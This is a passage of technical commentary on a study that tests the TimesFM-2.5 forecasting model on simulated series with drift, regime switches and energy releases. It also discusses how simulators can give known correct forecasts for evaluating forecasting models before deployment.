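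A similar doubt applies to the drift. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step, so about a quarter of the series with an upward drift of 0.05 are lower after 200 steps than at the start. A cautious forecaster should therefore not rely on the observed slope, and the lower drift in the TimesFM-2.5 forecasts may be an advantage.

The regime switches are better evidence of a failure because they involve little noise. When the line reverses every 25 steps, the input contains seven evenly spaced reversals, which should be enough to predict the next one, yet TimesFM-2.5 already began to lose the pattern. With 100 steps between reversals, the input contains only one, and no forecaster could know when to expect another. The study acknowledges that its results do not separate the effect of regime length from the effect of the number of reversals in the input.

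The energy-release result is hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the series rises by about 0.24 per step and would take about 208 steps to reach a threshold of 50. A 200-step input would then contain no release, and a forecaster could not be expected to predict one. But the study reports measured peaks near 75 and 100, which the formula could not produce in 200 steps, so the actual settings may have differed from the published ones.

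The analyst could use the simulator to settle most of these doubts. Its rules are known, so the analyst can calculate the best possible forecast for each setting and compare the model's forecast with that instead of with the input. Won's test does this for changes in an input, using the simulated plant's response as the correct one.

Changing the generating process gives realistic inputs and can provide known answers, but only for systems that someone can simulate. A grid operator could fit a simulator to real load data, but the simulated windows would be only as realistic as the fitted model, as with conditional imputation. The method also cannot explain a particular forecast. It cannot show whether yesterday's evening peak raised tonight's forecast, for example, because a change in β alters nearly every value in the window. It is more useful before deployment, when an operator choosing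 a forecaster can test how each candidate responds to a stronger daily cycle or a sudden change in demand.
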